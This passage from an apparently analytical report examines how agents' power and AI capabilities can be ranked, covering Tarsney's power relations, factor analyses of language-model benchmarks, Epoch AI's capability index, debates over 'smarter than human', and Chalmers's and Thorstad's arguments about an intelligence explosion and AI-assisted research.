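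Tarsney asks whether a ranking of positions by power can predict what agents choose when we don't know their goals. He considers agents that maximize expected utility, with utility functions drawn at random from some distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities, and give zero probability to agents that are indifferent among all outcomes. A ranking's predictions must be correct for *every* distribution that meets these conditions. Tarsney examines four relations.

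| Relation | The more powerful position offers | Random agents choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and some more | More often than not |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to change each one in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More often than not |

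An agent won't always choose the option that includes all of another's lotteries, because it may have no use for the additional ones. Suppose one port has ferries to three islands and another has ferries to only two of them, and no agent likes two islands equally. An agent whose favourite is the island that only the larger port serves will choose that port. Other agents are indifferent between the ports, so half of them choose the larger one too. Since each island is equally likely to be the favourite, two thirds of random agents choose the larger port.

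For interiority, suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, while another lets the agent choose any probabilities that give each outcome at least 20 percent. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes prefers the more flexible position, because it can improve on equal chances by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Relabelling outcomes lets us compare positions that lead to different places, such as a port with ferries to islands 1 and 2 and one with a ferry only to island 3. But it weakens the prediction. In Tarsney's counterexample, going left gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going right offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the left lottery into one of the two on the right, so going right gives more power by permuted inclusion.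 Yet agents go left if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, and right if they prefer 2 to 1. These preferences are equally likely, so the additional lottery doesn't make agents more likely to go right.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful trivially true and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney agrees that the results about inclusion and interiority are elementary but replies that they also show agents may take risks to gain power. In the example with three outcomes, an agent that values only one of them would accept up to a 44 percent risk of ending up with nothing of value in order to get the flexible position. An agent that likes two of the outcomes equally and doesn't value the third would accept a risk of up to 17 percent.

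### A veto or extra tickets

All four relations leave some positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no total ranking can do better and still make correct predictions about random agents.

A club that chooses among four restaurants by drawing a ticket can illustrate the proof. Normally each restaurant has one ticket. A member can have either a veto, which removes one restaurant, or two extra tickets for a restaurant of her choice. With the veto, each of the three remaining restaurants has a 1/3 chance of being drawn. With the extra tickets, her chosen restaurant has three of the six tickets, so its chance is 1/2, and each of the others has a 1/6 chance.

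An easily pleased member likes every restaurant equally except one, which is worth nothing to her. A hard-to-please member likes only one restaurant. The table gives their expected utilities.

| Member | Veto | Extra tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased member chooses the veto to protect against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please member chooses the tickets for a better chance of the one good outcome.

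Suppose nearly all random agents are easily pleased, but we don't know which restaurant each of them dislikes. This meets Tarsney's conditions, as long as we leave a small probability for every other kind of preference. A ranking that puts the tickets above the veto then makes the wrong prediction. If nearly all agents are hard to please instead, a ranking that puts the veto first is wrong. Ranking the two positions as equal also fails, because it predicts even odds under both distributions. So every ranking that compares these two positions fails for some distribution.

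Any measure that ranks every position must either use additional information about goals or give some wrong predictions. Tarsney considers a measure that takes the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. The veto and the tickets both score 0.646, although every easily pleased member prefers the veto and every hard-to-please member prefers the tickets.

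POWER also gives the two positions the same score, 0.6, if the utilities of the restaurants are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Squaring every utility puts the tickets ahead, 0.444 to 0.422, while taking square roots puts the veto ahead, 0.753 to 0.741. All three distributions treat the restaurants alike, so not knowing which outcomes an agent prefers gives us no reason to pick one distribution over another.

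### Absolute power

The incompleteness matters less if an agent can get nearly everything it might want. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A position with absolute power offers every possible lottery, so by inclusion it ranks above every position that lacks at least one. By interiority, it also ranks above every position in which an agent can't rule out any outcome. In the club, absolute power means choosing the restaurant, which gives both members a utility of 1. The hard-to-please member strictly prefers this to the veto and the tickets, and the easily pleased member has no reason to refuse it.

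Absolute power is an idealization, but near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose a member can give any restaurant she chooses a 97 percent chance, with 1 percent left for each of the others. The hard-to-please member gets 0.97, far more than the 1/2 she would get from the tickets. The easily pleased member gets 0.99, slightly less than the veto would give her. So near-absolute power is attractive for almost any goal, but an agent may still decline it if its alternatives are already very good or if getting it means giving up a lot.

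Tarsney concludes that ranking positions by power will be most informative about agents with a good chance of reaching absolute or near-absolute power. We may learn little from it about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from such power, and where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive options such as a quiet private life.

Several people can have absolute power in this sense at once. Tarsney imagines friends who all expect to order a pizza with mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each go along with any other suggestion. Each of them can bring about any order with certainty, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way, one of them could guarantee an order only if the others couldn't prevent it.

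## Whether measured abilities fall on one scale

Dominance leaves two agents unranked only when each is better than the other at something. If agents that did well at one task nearly always did well at the rest, this would rarely happen, and a single score would lose little information. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the test scores of humans and, more recently, of language models.

### The general factor

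In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no tendency. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Factor analysis tries to account for many correlations with a few unobserved quantities, called factors. In human data the largest factor, *g*, accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores (how widely they spread). Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible.

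A factor describes how scores vary within a population, and it doesn't define ability. Nearly every adult can recognize a cup, so a cup-recognition test would have almost no variance and contribute almost nothing to *g*, however hard it is to build a machine that passes.

A strong factor also does not prove that a single capacity causes people to do well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the well-established statistical regularity from the claim that such a capacity exists. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

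### Language models as test-takers

Factor analysis can be applied to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor.

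Ilić and Gignac removed near copies from 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. They expected several narrower factors beneath a general one, as in humans, but found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to 77 models without instruction training. Within each model family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

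Two studies from 2026 use data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models. They are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% for the largest factor, 82% for all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
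| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for the first component, about 97% for the first three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for a single factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% for the first component |

Except in the first study, these shares are well above the human figure. Part of the difference comes from test length. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests have less random error. When Ilić and Gignac kept only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, which is still higher than in humans.

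The share of variance each factor explains depends a good deal on the method. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 tasks and found that one factor explained 72 percent of their common variance. After a transformation that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale, the two largest factors explained 41 and 37 percent. A similar transformation of Zhu's data instead raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 91.8 percent.

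*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 leaderboard models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted held-out answers. But the separate factors alone did nearly as well, so a large first factor doesn't mean that the remaining variation is noise.

### How much one number keeps

If we assume that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of tests has the same correlation, we can estimate how often a single score would mislead us about two particular agents. A share of variance doesn't give us that frequency. The table uses 12 tests and compares a correlation of 0.5, close to the human average, with the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found for models.

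| For two agents picked at random | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests agree on which agent is better | 67% | 76% |
| The average of six tests and the average of the other six agree | 83% | 89% |
| One agent is ahead on all 12 tests | 15% | 35% |

Even with the higher correlation, dominance would leave about two thirds of pairs unranked. But the choice of weights would matter much less than for agents A and B in the earlier example. Two people who counted opposite halves of the tests would still agree on the order of nearly nine pairs in ten. One number therefore works well for someone who cares about average performance on many tests like these, but less well for someone who needs a particular skill.

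Zhu tested something similar with real data. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that an AI agent carries out in many steps. Zhu held out each of these in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. This small gain reversed under prediction methods based on decision trees, which fit the data less well. The test was also fairly easy, because the eleven always included the other three of these four benchmarks.

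### A capability index

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The approach comes from educational testing, where students may take exams of different difficulty, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying model, which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. If a model has capability *C*, and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *a*, the predicted score is

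1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 145 should score 50 percent, one at 155 should score 73 percent, and one at 165 should score 88 percent. Putting models and benchmarks on the same scale makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one, even if the old model fails every current benchmark and the new model gets full marks on every old benchmark.

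In this formula, a higher *C* raises the predicted score on every benchmark. A model with a higher value is therefore predicted to dominate any model with a lower one, and every exception counts as error. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so a model can have a value of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall.

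Because the index relies on the sizes of scores, its units need justification. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. We could stretch the top half of the scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and predict the same scores. The data therefore support the order of the models better than the distances between them.

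### Why models improve at everything together

Much of the first factor arises because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. Suppose coding and translation scores were uncorrelated among the models of any one year, with a standard deviation of 5 points each, but both average scores rose by 10 points a year. Across four years of models, the correlation between coding and translation scores would be 0.83.

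Release date and model size seem to explain part of the correlation between benchmarks. The median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73 in Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. In Zhu's study, release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor. Removing the release-date trend lowers the factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but with so few models the true effect could range from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. When Kearns controlled for model size instead, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

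The trend is mostly real progress, but it means that a single score is more useful for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 than for comparing two models released in the same month. The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. This is weak evidence, because the first group had only eight models and the second had four.

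Models are also less independent than people. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few originals, and Krakauer notes that most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also try to do well on all the popular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. The general factor in the contingent world would therefore last only as long as developers kept working on every ability. A developer that cared about a single skill could build a model that was excellent at it and poor at the rest.

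The same post offers a little evidence for the contingent world. The first component of the index's data captures about half the variance. A second, borderline component separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the computer-task extreme are all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, and suggests benchmarking models on something unusual that nobody has trained them for.

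The choice of benchmarks can also create a large first component. Suppose a test suite has three mathematics tests whose scores are perfectly correlated and a drawing test whose scores are unrelated to them. The first component captures 75 percent of the variance but contains no information about drawing. In the study of 156 models, all ten benchmarks were closely related to the single factor, so none was left out in this way, but the factor still can't reflect abilities that the benchmarks didn't test.

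### Strengths and weaknesses that models share

Claude Fable 5.2, a later version of Claude, shows how uneven a single system can be. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2 percent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. The model scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional.

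The exam and the index don't share a scale, and an easier set of projects would have narrowed the gap. The contrast is still informative because ordinary professionals complete freelance projects for a living, while few people could answer many of the exam's questions.

Yet the same results from Anthropic also fit the idea of a general factor. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than competing models on using a computer, simulated robotics, freelance projects, hard academic questions and reading charts. Its lead ranged from more than 25 points on simulated robotics to less than one point on charts. It came first on a test of office work by one scoring method and second by another. Anthropic chose which tests to publish, but a model that leads on nearly all of them comes close to dominating its competitors.

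This is not a contradiction, because factor analysis ignores models' average score on each task. If every model lost 30 points on every visual test, the correlations and the first factor would stay the same, so this method can't detect a weakness that all models share.

Vision seems to be such a weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 short image questions that people find easy, including counting and reading text. The factor studies could hardly have detected this, because Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests and Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis. Requiring scores on it would have cut Zhu's sample from 96 models to at most 66.

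### Humans and machines on the same tests

Even a perfect general factor among models and another among people wouldn't put both groups on one scale. People who are good at mental arithmetic tend to be good at other mental tests, but a pocket calculator is better than any of them at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The table illustrates this with invented scores on two tests.

| Test-taker | Visual puzzles | Science questions |
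|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90 | 30 |
| Person 2 | 94 | 40 |
| Person 3 | 98 | 50 |
| Model 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 55 | 75 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 90 |

Within each group, the two tests have a correlation of 1, and dominance ranks every pair. But every person is incomparable with every model. Across all six, the correlation is −0.58, so someone who studied only one group would be wrong about the whole. An index like Epoch AI's couldn't fit these scores, because it would have to place the people above the models to predict the puzzle results and below them to predict the science results.

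One alternative is to report several abilities separately, recording how difficult a task of each kind has to be before a system starts to fail. Unlike a factor, such a profile doesn't depend on which other systems are in the sample. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that builds these profiles for AI systems, argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble one for humans, and AI may need a different one. According to the blog, some studies find one factor and others find three because of a failure to meet such conditions.

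Definitions of human-level AI can also start from a list of abilities. Krakauer cites a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The proposal takes its list from a leading theory of human intelligence, which places broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below *g*. If such a definition requires a system to match the adult on every ability, it is a test of dominance. If it averages the abilities, a large surplus in knowledge can offset a failure in vision.

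A profile would also show whether the gaps are closing. Model 3 already scores far above every person in the table on science questions. If a successor kept that score and reached 99 on the puzzles, it would dominate all three people.

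## Whether "smarter than human" needs a single scale

Warnings about AI often concern machines that are "smarter than humans", but few people who use the phrase have a list of abilities in mind. In 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that the phrase is meaningless. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so there is no single scale with animals at the bottom, people above them and machines at the top.

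### Many kinds of thinking

Kelly asks for the correct ranking by intelligence of eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and nobody can give one. Zoologists have found large differences in how animals think and can measure many separate abilities, but they have no single measure that covers them all. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person.

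On this view, calculators and search engines already exceed us in some dimensions, and later machines will exceed us in more. Kelly expects hundreds of new kinds of minds that are different from human minds but not superior to them.

The lack of a common scale isn't enough for that conclusion, because a machine that was better than people at everything would rank above them on any reasonable scale. Kelly therefore needs a second claim, that no single machine will be better at everything. He bases this on the engineer's rule that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything a body can do. If both claims are right, people and machines will remain incomparable.

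*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* describes a similar disagreement among AI researchers. Realists hold that one computational process underlies intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that ranking systems across settings is impossible or meaningless.

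Realists and pluralists disagree about commensurability, here meaning whether all forms of intelligence can be compared along one dimension or a few. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and people have found different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist would answer that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's description, and that ants and people are doing different things.

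Realism in this sense doesn't require a total ranking. A realist can believe there is one best way of turning computing resources into performance and still accept that different systems are best under different resource limits. This is close to the partial ordering that Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for.

If pluralists judge every species by how well it copes in its own setting, all surviving species count as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. The paper suggests that other properties then become more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. A pluralist who finds "smarter than humans" meaningless can still ask whether a particular machine could defeat particular humans. Pluralists in AI research tend to worry more about present harms in specific settings than about superintelligence, but their view of intelligence doesn't guarantee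 that machines are safe.

### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated April 1, applies Kelly's kind of reasoning to size. It gives seven mock arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human, though it concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". One argument is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. According to this argument, people who predict larger-than-human machines have no particular metric in mind, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some metrics and smaller on others.

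A container ship is larger than a person in height, volume and weight, so we can call it larger without agreeing on a formula for size. The parody therefore shows that one thing can be clearly greater than another even when there are many measures and nobody has chosen one.

The parody doesn't refute the claim about trade-offs. A shipbuilder can increase height, volume and weight together, whereas a lamp post is tall but thin. If mental abilities compete for the same resources, machines might be like lamp posts, each far beyond us in one ability. We know ships are possible because we have seen them, but the parody can't provide similar evidence about minds.

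Another mock argument is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. This resembles the hope that people working with AI will always outperform AI by itself. Even if that were true, the AI could still outperform the people, just as a ship is larger than its captain. The hope is also less certain than the mock argument's claim, because adding a person always adds size but can make a decision worse.

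### Better at everything, or at enough

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton CITP's blog, argues that one mind is more intelligent than another if it is superior in every dimension. It gives the example of center fielders in baseball, who have to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power, among other things. Every major league center fielder is far better than the blogger at each of these skills, and is therefore a better center fielder, however much throwing counts relative to hitting.

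"Smarter than humans" can be defined without a common scale as dominance, which means being at least as good as humans in every dimension and better in at least one. This definition suggests that machines will pass us in one dimension after another rather than all at once, with a long period in which each side is better at something.

A reader of the post asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence as well as we know those of a center fielder. We don't, so "better at everything" has to mean everything on some stated list, and a critic can always propose an addition. If the list includes every computable environment, no agent is best at everything on it, as the buddy environments showed.

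Dominance is also a stricter standard than we use elsewhere. People don't dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns, but it still makes sense to call people smarter. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, a person scores 0.9 on every ability except remembering acorns, where she scores 0.1, and a squirrel's scores are the reverse. The person has the higher weighted average if remembering acorns gets less than half of the total weight. Everyone who gives it less than half will therefore agree on the order, even if they disagree about the other weights. Sen described this kind of partial comparison.

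Kelly's trade-offs don't rule out dominance either. Suppose a mind divides its resources between two abilities, and its skill at each equals the amount it puts in. A person with 20 units might put 10 into each. A machine with 100 units that put 50 into each would lose to a specialist that put all 100 into one ability, as Kelly says a generalist must, but it would still beat the person at both. A system could also contain many specialist programs and pass each task to the right one. The trade-off would keep machines from dominating people only if people were already close to the limit of what any mind can do with any amount of resources.

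Kelly asks why that limit couldn't be at or near the human level, but he offers no evidence that it is. He ends by granting that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI existing is greater than zero. In the factor studies, the abilities of AI models mostly rose together, which also counts against a strong trade-off so far, though that may be because developers worked on all of them at once.

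### Good's argument and its first restatement

One well-known argument for superintelligence starts from the ability to design machines, not from a comparison of finished minds. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

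Good's definition is a form of dominance, since it covers all intellectual activities, but his argument uses only one of them, designing machines. A machine that surpassed people only at that could start the same process. However, "even better machines" could mean machines that are better at design or machines that are better at everything. If they are better only at design, the process could produce machines that are extraordinary designers but don't surpass human intelligence in general.

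In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) first assumes for simplicity that a measure assigns every system an amount of intelligence. He defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition requires more than a ranking because it compares distances in intelligence.

The argument's crucial assumption is what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He points out that whether the argument works depends on how intelligence is measured. The table illustrates this with two invented scales for the same five machines, each designed by the one before. A score of *x* on the first scale is 2 − 1/*x* on the second.

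| Machine | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.94 |

Both scales rank the machines in the same order, but on the first, intelligence doubles with every generation and grows without limit, while on the second, each gain is half the previous one and no machine reaches 2. Chalmers replies that we should use only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting, but this will not reassure people who doubt that "amount of intelligence" means anything.

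### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers then restates the argument without a general measure of intelligence. It needs only a capacity *G* that helps systems create systems with more of it, and a capacity *H* that we care about and that rises with *G*. For example, *G* could be programming ability and *H* a specific kind of reasoning.

The formal version has three definitions.

- *G′* of a system is the highest level of *G* that it could give to a system it creates.
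- *G* strictly tracks *G′* if, whenever one system has more *G* than another, its *G′* is higher by at least the same ratio.
- *G* loosely tracks *H* if, for any level of *H*, every system with enough *G* exceeds that level.

The argument then has two premises.

1. *G* is self-amplifying, starting from us. This means that we can create a system with more *G* than we have, and that *G* strictly tracks *G′* along the chain of better and better systems that follows.
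2. *G* loosely tracks *H* along that chain.

There will therefore be systems whose *G* and *H* are far above human levels, unless something prevents them from using their capacities. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters". They include disasters, a lack of motivation to build the next system, and deliberate prevention.

Suppose human programming ability is 1 and the best system we can create has an ability of 1.1. By strict tracking, that system can create one with at least 1.1 times the ability of the best we could make, or 1.21. The next can reach 1.331, and after 49 generations programming ability is more than 100 times the human level. If the level of reasoning we care about requires a thousandfold increase in programming ability, reaching it takes 73 generations.

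The premises need to hold only for one type of system that we could build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach the level in question. It is enough for *G* to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have *H*, even if *G* doesn't correlate with *H* itself. In Chalmers's example, *H* is happiness. Better designers may be better at designing happy systems, if they choose to, even though they probably aren't happier themselves.

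So the argument needs a good deal of structure within one capacity, but not a total ranking of minds by overall intelligence. A measure of *G* has to rank every system in the chain, although programmers, too, can be better at one kind of program and worse at another. Strict tracking also compares ratios, so "1.1 times as much programming ability" must mean something. If we apply the second scale from the table to programming ability, premise 1 can fail even though the machines are the same.

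We could avoid these ratios by naming a series of levels, such as the ability to complete particular research projects, and claiming that a system at each level could create one at the next. The second premise is easier to state, because once we choose a level of *H*, we only need to know whether systems exceed it. For instance, *H* could be one of the specific abilities on which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith base their accounts of AI risk.

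Chalmers considers the correlation between capacities an open question. Scientific ability seems more likely than a capacity for happiness to rise with programming ability, and correlations found in humans may not hold in artificial systems. He expects enough capacities to rise together to make an intelligence explosion interesting. He thinks the most likely obstacle to one is that people or machines will choose not to build the next system.

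### Is intelligence just betterness?

Hanson doubted that there is anything general to improve. He published "The Betterness Explosion" on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in June 2011, during a long debate with Yudkowsky that Hanania recounts in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. In the comments, Hanson wrote that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is "pretty much" a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are "unlikely to add great power".

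If "intelligent" just means good at many things, then a more intelligent machine is by definition better at many things, perhaps including machine design. But that definition gives us no reason to think that a single improvement would help with all of them, just as we wouldn't expect one discovery to improve every tool in a workshop.

A commenter called the comparison a straw man. The commenter agreed that it is absurd to look for one mechanism that makes better tea, better cars and better planets, but argued that there could well be mechanisms that support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and that improving them could raise performance across the board. That is possible, but realists already believe it and pluralists deny it, so it can't settle the dispute between them.

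Chalmers's restatement is a better answer because programming ability is much narrower than betterness, and we can test whether good programmers build better programmers. Hanson's doubt then applies to the second premise, since we still need a reason to expect other abilities to improve along with programming.

Another commenter argued that self-improvement doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Someone with a mind in software could add some artificial neurons, see whether it runs mazes better, and keep the change if it does. A third commenter doubted that a machine could tell whether a more intelligent successor was sane. Both are right about some cases. Trial and error can work with mazes because they are easy to score, but a good score is little evidence about abilities or motives that the maze doesn't test.

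### Whether growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that we have good reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth beyond that level.

As direct evidence for proportionality, Chalmers compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says their relatively small difference in design ability led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this describes a single moment at the very start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computers, so the example doesn't connect design ability to intelligence. Chalmers allows that we could drop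 intelligence and speak only of design ability, but then it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

These objections seem correct, and they leave the proportionality thesis without much support from history. A modest failure of the thesis would stop the explosion. In an example from Chalmers, a 10 percent increase leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain never reaches 22 percent, however many generations follow.

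Thorstad gives several reasons to expect diminishing returns. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, so chip makers kept up their pace only by spending far more. Artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. Shortages of energy and materials can also limit growth, as can a single slow step. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster.

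Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, citing 2022 data on weather prediction, protein folding, and Elo ratings in chess and Go. The evidence from games depends on the choice of scale, because when a player's Elo rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

A similar problem arises in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025). MMLU, a multiple-choice test, has a maximum score of 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. El Louadi takes the shrinking gains as a sign of diminishing returns, noting that they fell from 16.1 points a year in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose.

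People who predict explosive growth have the same burden. Bostrom models the growth rate of intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. (He calls design effort "optimization power", a term this report uses differently.) On his assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad objects that, in his historical evidence, Bostrom treats growth in computer hardware as growth in intelligence and ignores the rising research effort behind it. Bostrom's model also needs a unit of intelligence, but Chalmers's restatement does not. If we choose one capacity instead, we can at least look at how it is changing.

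### One capacity: AI research

AI research is a natural choice for *G*, because its products include better AI researchers. In November 2025, El Louadi wrote that no leading model had proposed and validated a new kind of architecture that its creators hadn't supplied. He concluded that there was no recorded instance of what Good described.

Less than a year later, in August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, according to an estimate in the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

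Such figures have to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once systems score close to the maximum. On a test of reproducing published research, AI systems went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later.

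Anthropic's other figures differ greatly depending on what they measure. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that the widely shared figure for Claude's share of merged code in May measures code, not people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that code output per engineer had risen eightfold since 2024, but that the real gain in productivity was unclear. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic gave higher figures for both Claude's share of code and code output per engineer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

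| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times (third quarter of 2026) |
| Share of research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Speed of research, compared with no AI help | | Less than 2 times (August 2026) |

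A huge increase in code can come with only a modest increase in research speed. Suppose writing code once took half of a project's time. Making it 8 times faster makes the whole project 1.78 times as fast, and making it 45 times faster raises that only to 1.96. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, although a human bottleneck may disappear if AI learns to do that work too.

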